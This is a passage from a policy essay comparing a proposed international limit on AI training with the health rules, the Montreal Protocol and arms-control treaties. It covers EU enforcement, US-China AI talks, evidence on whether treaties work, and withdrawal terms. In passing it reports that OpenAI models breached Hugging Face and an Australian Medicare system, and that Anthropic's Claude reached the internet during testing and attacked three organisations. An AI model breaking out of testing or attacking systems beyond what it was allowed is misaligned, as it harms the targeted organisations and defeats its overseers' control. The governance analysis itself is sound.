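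The suit also strengthens the case for a limit that states impose. Companies may lobby together for a law, and obeying a law is not a conspiracy. A pause arranged among the companies themselves would be exposed to suits like this one from its first day, and any company that wanted to leave could cite the legal risk as a credible reason.

### Oversight: the EU's first case

Unlike WHO, the European Commission can demand evidence and punish a refusal. Its enforcement powers over general-purpose AI began on 2 August 2026, and that summer's incidents were the first serious occasion to use them. OpenAI's models had breached Hugging Face, and Anthropic had disclosed that its Claude model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

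In October, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about the breaches and whether they had affected organisations in the EU. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the replies. The maximum fine is 3 percent of yearly sales, so a company with sales of $30 billion would risk $900 million, which may not outweigh the value of a lasting lead in AI.

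The AI Act may not cover these incidents. It exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing, so lawyers mentioned in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) dispute whether it applies. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the breaches could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the lawyers are right, the most closely watched AI law has a gap where a limit on AI would need to be strongest, because a forbidden training run would also be internal work on an unreleased model.

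An investigation would also fall on the two companies that disclosed their incidents. The Commission can hardly ignore breaches that companies have admitted to, and a fine might make all developers more careful. But a developer that never searched its logs has nothing to explain to the Commission, and punishing those that did would give it a reason not to start. South Africa faced a similar penalty for openness when other countries imposed travel bans after it reported Omicron. The Commission could reduce the problem by lowering fines for companies that disclose promptly, and by penalising delay more heavily than the incident itself.

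### Washington, Beijing and the United Nations

Commitments between states have been much vaguer than those of companies. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). They met again in Washington in late September. According to the Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026), Xi urged safeguards and Trump resisted curbs, the opposite of what one might expect given the American public's worry about AI.

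The summit ended without a formal AI agreement, but each government published a short text afterwards. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes both, and they match almost word for word. They provide for a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange in or by November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. Neither passage defines an incident, sets a deadline for reporting one or names the officials who would handle it. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that, days earlier, negotiators had discussed a system for incidents that threaten national security. The published wording dropped that condition, which makes the channel broader on paper and lets each side decide which incidents it covers.

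The IHR are far more specific than the agreement on the AI channel, and China still withheld data in January 2020. A government could say nothing through the channel for years without breaking that agreement, so for now the channel is useless as a test of compliance. It may have other uses, since *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy 2026) argues that the two capitals need a habit of talking before an emergency.

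The November talks, in Shenzhen, produced even less in writing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) points out that the written statements released after the talks did not include that agreement. China's account said more generally that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Trump mentioned "joint guardrails" without giving details.

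Bessent's wording shows why a written text matters. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that in the interview he first spoke of "any military decisions" and then of major military operations. An AI system that picks targets for a small drone strike would break the first version but might well satisfy the second. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. Two years earlier, when President Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, both governments at least included the agreement in their published summaries.

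The US and China kept competing during the talks. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Bessent said this rivalry would not affect the military understanding. He may be right, since neither army obviously gains from letting a machine start a war. A training limit would be harder to separate from the rivalry, because it would restrict what the two countries are competing over.

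UN talks on AI have drawn broad participation but little commitment. In the summer of 2026, the UN convened all 193 member states in Geneva for the first session of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, informed by a first report from an independent scientific panel. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes the session as one of several meetings held within about six weeks. Hiscott and Hendrycks report that AI was again a major subject among leaders at the General Assembly in September. At the 2025 Assembly, more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, had called on governments to agree on binding red lines for AI by the end of 2026. Governments have not reached such an agreement, with a few weeks left in the year.

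### Which health patterns recur

As during Covid, reports came late for a mixture of reasons. A surprising amount of OpenAI's delay came from slow detection. Weak capacity did not explain rich states' conduct well during Covid, but one of the best-funded companies in the world took nearly eight weeks to notice what its own agent had done. Any duty to report incidents will therefore need to come with a duty to look for them, with its own deadlines, or the companies that do the least to find incidents will report the fewest.

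Promises also weakened as they became harder to keep, as happened with the travel advice between 2009 and 2020. Companies readily described their models' abilities but mostly did not document weight security, and Anthropic gave up the pledge that would have been most burdensome. The parallel is loose, because fear drove governments to close their borders, whereas Anthropic cited competition. Competition is the motive that would matter under an AI limit, so Anthropic's reversal is a closer precedent than any border closure, though it is a single case.

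Reversals of AI commitments have not so far spread the way border closures did in early 2020. OpenAI still shelved a model seven months after Anthropic's reversal in February 2026. But one company delaying one product is very different from a race between governments. In the race models, cooperation collapses only after a known breach of a mutual agreement, and no such agreement has existed.

Those who report AI incidents have been punished less harshly than South Africa's experience with Omicron would suggest. Australia responded to the Medicare breach with a taskforce, a rapid review and plans for an AI safety law in 2027. This counts somewhat against the expectation that governments would punish a country more readily for reporting an AI incident than for reporting an outbreak. But the breach did little direct damage, and OpenAI is from an allied country and had reported the breach to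 the victim. Australia might have responded very differently if a Chinese model had done the same thing.

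## Comparisons with other treaties

Governments wrote the International Health Regulations to control disease, so treaties that restrict weapons or industrial products may be a better guide to an AI limit. Advocates of AI agreements often cite both kinds of treaty. *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026) names nuclear weapons and infectious diseases as global risks that governments have managed before. Robinson is a former president of Ireland, and Üzümcü used to run the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which inspects states under the chemical weapons ban. But states broke the health rules and the weapons bans for different reasons and with different consequences.

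### What studies of treaties have found

In 2022 Steven Hoffman, a co-author of the Stellenbosch Consensus, and colleagues published a review in PNAS of every statistical study of treaty effects they could find. They searched 24,096 records and found 224 studies. Co-author Mathieu Poirier explains in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that only about 82 of these gave enough detail for the team to combine their results, and that the analysis covered 53 treaties. That is a small fraction of the more than 250,000 treaties that exist.

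In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman report that treaties on trade and finance made measurable progress towards their goals, while those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security did not. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results and was associated with more child labour and no improvement in health. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards, since breaking them has few consequences.

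Among treaties outside trade and finance, the team also compared four design features. Treaties with enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from treaty bodies, did better than those without. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency rules made no clear difference. In Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, Hoffman applied this finding to the talks on the IHR and the Pandemic Agreement, and argued that countries that want treaties to matter will push for enforcement. The negotiators instead gave the IHR a non-punitive committee, which is oversight without enforcement. If an AI agreement relied on reputation, as Finke assumes, it would have the same weakness.

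Treaties also did better when fewer countries negotiated them, and Poirier mentions groups of fewer than about five. This is encouraging for an agreement that starts with the United States and China. But the review left out bilateral treaties, including the arms treaties that such an agreement would most resemble.

The review is also weak evidence about the health rules themselves. Its published advance plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, listed health as a field to compare, but health is not among the six fields in the results. To combine the studies, the team converted each result to a Z-statistic, which divides an estimated effect by its margin of uncertainty. A small effect measured in thousands of observations can therefore score higher than a large effect measured in a few dozen. This makes the results better evidence of whether treaties had any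 effect than of how large it was. The finding on enforcement is a correlation, which could arise because governments accept penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to keep.

A similar problem affects studies of single treaties. As Downs and colleagues argued, governments avoid treaties they expect to break, so members may behave better than non-members even if the treaty changes nothing. Adjusting for wealth or type of government does not help if the real difference is something unmeasured, such as a government's intentions.

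Chaudoin, Hays and Hicks (2016), in *Do We Really Know the WTO Cures Cancer?*, tested how serious the problem is with a kind of placebo trial. They took 94 statistical analyses from 16 published studies of subjects that have little to do with trade, such as torture, literacy and whether a country has a legislature. They added only one variable to each analysis, membership of the World Trade Organization or its predecessor. Membership seemed to matter in about a third of the analyses, compared with the tenth or so expected by chance alone. According to these results, joining the trade body lengthened life expectancy by about 2 percent. The usual statistical corrections did not solve the problem and sometimes produced new false results.

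Because countries choose which treaties to join, the good results for trade treaties are more doubtful than the poor results elsewhere. Chaudoin and colleagues expect this selection to make treaties look better than they are in most cases, so treaties that show no benefit even with this bias have probably achieved little. Human rights treaties may be an exception if abusive governments are especially keen to sign them.

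Selection does not necessarily explain every apparent treaty effect. In *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied to a critic who attributed the apparent effect of a commitment to the International Monetary Fund to the kind of states that accepted it. They used matching, which compares countries that are alike in other respects, and still found a clear effect, close in size to the original estimate. But matching only accounts for differences that researchers can measure, so unmeasured differences in intentions could still explain the result.

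The IHR partly avoid the problem of self-selection because membership is close to automatic, so the parties in 2020 included governments that might never have chosen to join. States that joined an agreement to limit AI would have volunteered for a burdensome restriction. For that reason alone, they should comply more often than states did with the travel advice, although they would also have more to gain by cheating.

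The review also found that effects were largest at signing, much smaller after ratification and absent after the treaty took legal force. Poirier and Hoffman think negotiations may change how governments behave. But governments may also sign once they have already changed course. AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, describes signing as an easy public signal and ratification as a slower, harder step that requires support at home. By that standard, the declarations on AI that governments signed at Bletchley in 2023 and Seoul in 2024 were mostly signals, so they are weak evidence that the same governments would ratify a limit.

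### Five features of the agreements

An average across treaties hides the differences that matter most for AI. The table compares the IHR and a possible AI limit with three agreements that restrict a technology or a product. The entries for the AI limit are inferences from published proposals.

| Feature | IHR | Montreal Protocol | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Biological Weapons Convention | AI limit |
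|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parties that matter | Any of 196 | Makers and heavy users of ozone-depleting chemicals | Five recognised nuclear powers and the states able to build a bomb | Any state with advanced microbiology | Two at first, more if training gets cheaper |
| Gain from cheating | Trade kept for a time, or political cover | Cheaper chemicals for companies | A nuclear deterrent | A weapon of doubtful military use | Possibly a lasting lead |
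| Ease of detection | Immediate for border closures, slow for hidden outbreaks | Air samples reveal emissions, but slowly | Good at declared sites, poor at secret ones | Very poor, with no inspections | Good at large declared sites, poor at small hidden ones |
| Penalties | None | Possible loss of aid and trading rights | UN sanctions, unless a permanent member vetoes them | Complaint to the Security Council, with the same veto | None, or sanctions and finally force, depending on the proposal |
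| Exit | No clause for WHO members; six months' notice for other parties | One year's notice, after four years | Three months' notice | Three months' notice | Four or 12 months' notice, depending on the proposal |

The best-documented failure under the health rules is China's delay in releasing the genome in January 2020. It led to outside reviews and much criticism, but no penalty.

The Montreal Protocol had a serious breach in the 2010s. Its members had agreed to end production of CFC-11, a chemical used in insulating foam, by 2010. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions had been rising since about 2012. Campaigners then found Chinese foam makers who admitted using the chemical, and scientists used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace roughly half of the increase to eastern China. China's government said the illegal use it had found was small, but it raided factories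 and tightened its monitoring. By 2019 global emissions were back to about their earlier level, and nobody had imposed sanctions.

The CFC-11 violations under the Montreal Protocol are the most hopeful precedent for an AI limit, because private companies broke the rule and their government stopped them once outsiders had exposed it. However, the Chinese state gained almost nothing from cheap foam, whereas it might gain a great deal from a powerful model. Detection also took about six years even though anyone could sample the atmosphere for the emissions, and a training run leaves no such record outside the data centre.

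*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) examines five security agreements and a case of suspected or proven non-compliance under each. Its example for the Non-Proliferation Treaty is Iran, which secretly invested in a nuclear programme from the late 1990s. An exiled opposition group exposed the work in 2002. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) then found that Iran had violated its obligations, but UN sanctions began only in December 2006. In 2015 Iran accepted strict limits and inspections in return for sanctions relief. The United States left that deal in 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions, although the IAEA had reported that Iran was complying. Iran then reduced its compliance, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites.

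Inspectors could confirm a suspicion, but the tip came from someone else. Starting in 2018, Iran lost the benefits of the nuclear deal while it was keeping its side, which would give China another reason, besides the American exit from WHO, to doubt a promise from Washington.

The Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention on a far larger scale. Its secret programme, Biopreparat, ran from 1973 to 1991, employed more than 50,000 people and produced anthrax and smallpox as weapons. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected a breach, but the convention gave nobody the power to inspect. The full size of the programme became known only after two of its scientists defected, Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989 and Ken Alibek in 1992. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the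 violation, and Russia faced no formal penalty. Negotiators later worked on an inspection system, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that cheats could still hide their work at undeclared sites and worrying that inspections would expose commercial secrets.

Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, is a warning against relying on whistleblowers to expose secret AI projects. Its huge workforce kept the secret for about 16 years, and a covert AI project would need far fewer staff. An American engineer who spoke out would risk much less than a Soviet scientist did, but the risk would be closer to the Soviet scientist's for someone on a Chinese or military project.

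Inspectors also need someone to act on what they find. Syria joined the chemical weapons ban in 2013 and kept using the weapons. The OPCW suspended some of Syria's membership rights in 2021, but Russia used its vetoes in the UN Security Council to protect Syria. The United States and China also have vetoes, so the Council could not punish either of the two states that matter most to an AI limit.

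The draft by Scher and colleagues tries to avoid this by letting members act outside the Executive Council, but it has a similar gap. A surprise inspection of a suspected site would need the Council's consensus, so the United States or China could block one on its own territory. The chemical weapons ban requires a three-quarters majority to stop a surprise inspection. But no state has ever requested one, so even a strong power to inspect may go unused when using it means accusing another government.

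Wasil and colleagues conclude that an AI agreement would need robust verification, while the PNAS review found no clear benefit from oversight. The two findings are compatible because, in the restraint model, a treaty needs both a high chance of detecting violations and a large loss for any government caught violating it.

### Leaving an AI limit

A government that wants to escape a treaty may leave openly instead of cheating. Finke surveyed the exit terms of eight comparable agreements and found that none defines when the whole treaty should end because it has achieved its purpose. They mostly set out how a single state may leave early.

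| Treaty | Notice | States that have left |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | Two years, with no reason required | Japan, which gave notice in 1934 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Six months, for extraordinary events | United States, 2002 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Three months, for extraordinary events | North Korea, 2003 (disputed) |
| Paris climate agreement | One year, after the first three | United States, 2020 and 2026 |
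| Biological Weapons Convention | Three months, for extraordinary events | None |
| Montreal Protocol | One year, after the first four | None |

The United States accounts for three of these five exits. The sample is small and Finke did not choose it to measure how often states leave, but it adds to the evidence that American withdrawal is a serious risk for an AI limit. The empty rows do not show that members complied, since the Soviet Union stayed in the Biological Weapons Convention throughout the years it violated the treaty. Members of the Paris agreement have also broken its rules without leaving. New climate plans were due in February 2025, but only 57 of 194 parties had submitted one by September.

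In March 1993 North Korea gave three months' notice that it would withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It then negotiated with the United States and suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving after all and claimed that only one day of the old notice period remained. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, and UN sanctions have not stopped its weapons programme. The notice period gave diplomats time to negotiate in 1993, when North Korea was open to a deal, but did not prevent it from leaving ten years later.

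Finke recommends that an AI limit last five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. If members could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the limit for two years or let it end. A member could withdraw on four months' notice if extraordinary events justified it.

Finke based the four-month notice period on a scenario in which a state outside the agreement, previously far behind, obtains enough chips for a training run at the ceiling and starts to build a data centre for them. Members need to be able to leave in time to stay ahead, and the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. The notice period is fairly short compared with other treaties, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements that two legal scholars analysed.

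That reasoning depends on a high ceiling. Finke assumes that a run at the limit would use about as much computation as one American data centre contributes to a current frontier model. Scher and colleagues propose a much lower ceiling, which a few hundred chips would be enough to reach, so an outsider might not need to build anything. Finke acknowledges that construction would be faster at a smaller scale, and would not recommend a withdrawal clause if no outsider could realistically catch up.

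Scher and colleagues propose a treaty with no end date and 12 months' notice for withdrawal. A departing state would spend the year removing its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment from its territory or disabling them, and could still face sanctions and force if it then pursued superintelligence. This protects the members that stay, whereas Finke's short notice mainly protects the departing state. But it is hard to imagine the United States or China giving up its chips to leave a treaty. Scher and colleagues admit that barriers to withdrawal are difficult in practice, and mention stronger ones, such as switches that would let each country permanently shut down the other's clusters.

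A fixed term also has the drawback, as Finke points out, that companies can prepare for a race on the day the limit ends, for example by building data centres in advance. An end date might still make it easier for a government to join, and a five-year commitment that a government keeps is better than a permanent one that it abandons after two years.

### Health rules or arms control

The best argument for comparing AI limits with health rules is that outbreaks and AI both force governments to act quickly on poor information. In January 2020 nobody knew how deadly the virus was or how well travel bans would work, and governments had days to decide. AI capabilities also change within months, and nobody knows how much computation is dangerous. Nuclear negotiators had more time and knew what a warhead could do. The 2015 deal with Iran came thirteen years after its nuclear programme was exposed,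 whereas the newest AI models of 2026 would have been hard to imagine in 2021.

Self-reporting is the other strong parallel. WHO learned about the outbreak in Wuhan from what local officials had published, and Australia learned about the Medicare breach from the company responsible. In both cases the people who had the facts were doctors or engineers doing ordinary civilian work, whereas nuclear inspectors look for a weapons programme that a state has deliberately set up.

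One argument for comparing AI limits to arms control is that two governments, which are military rivals, could make an AI limit work or fail. Such rivals have kept agreements to limit technology before. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty restricted a technology that neither side had fully developed, and it lasted from 1972 to 2002, through some of the worst years of the Cold War.

Rivalry can also end inspections for reasons unrelated to compliance. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each side to inspect the other's forces. Russia stopped the inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both governments said they would still respect the numerical limits, but neither could check the other's compliance as well as before, and the treaty has since expired. A crisis over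 Taiwan could also end any inspections of American and Chinese data centres.

Arms control may also make restraint look easier than it would be for AI. The United States and the Soviet Union each had thousands of warheads, so a few dozen hidden missiles would not have changed the balance between them, and each could tolerate some uncertainty about the other's compliance. Governments that believe one training run could give a rival a decisive lead would tolerate much less uncertainty, and might leave the agreement if they merely suspected a violation.

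Arms control is still the better guide to whether Washington and Beijing would comply with a limit on AI training, because it is the only one of these cases in which rivals gave up something each wanted for use against the other. The health rules are the better guide to whether either government would promptly report an accident, and to how others would react if it did. The Montreal Protocol may be a better guide than either to how the companies would behave.
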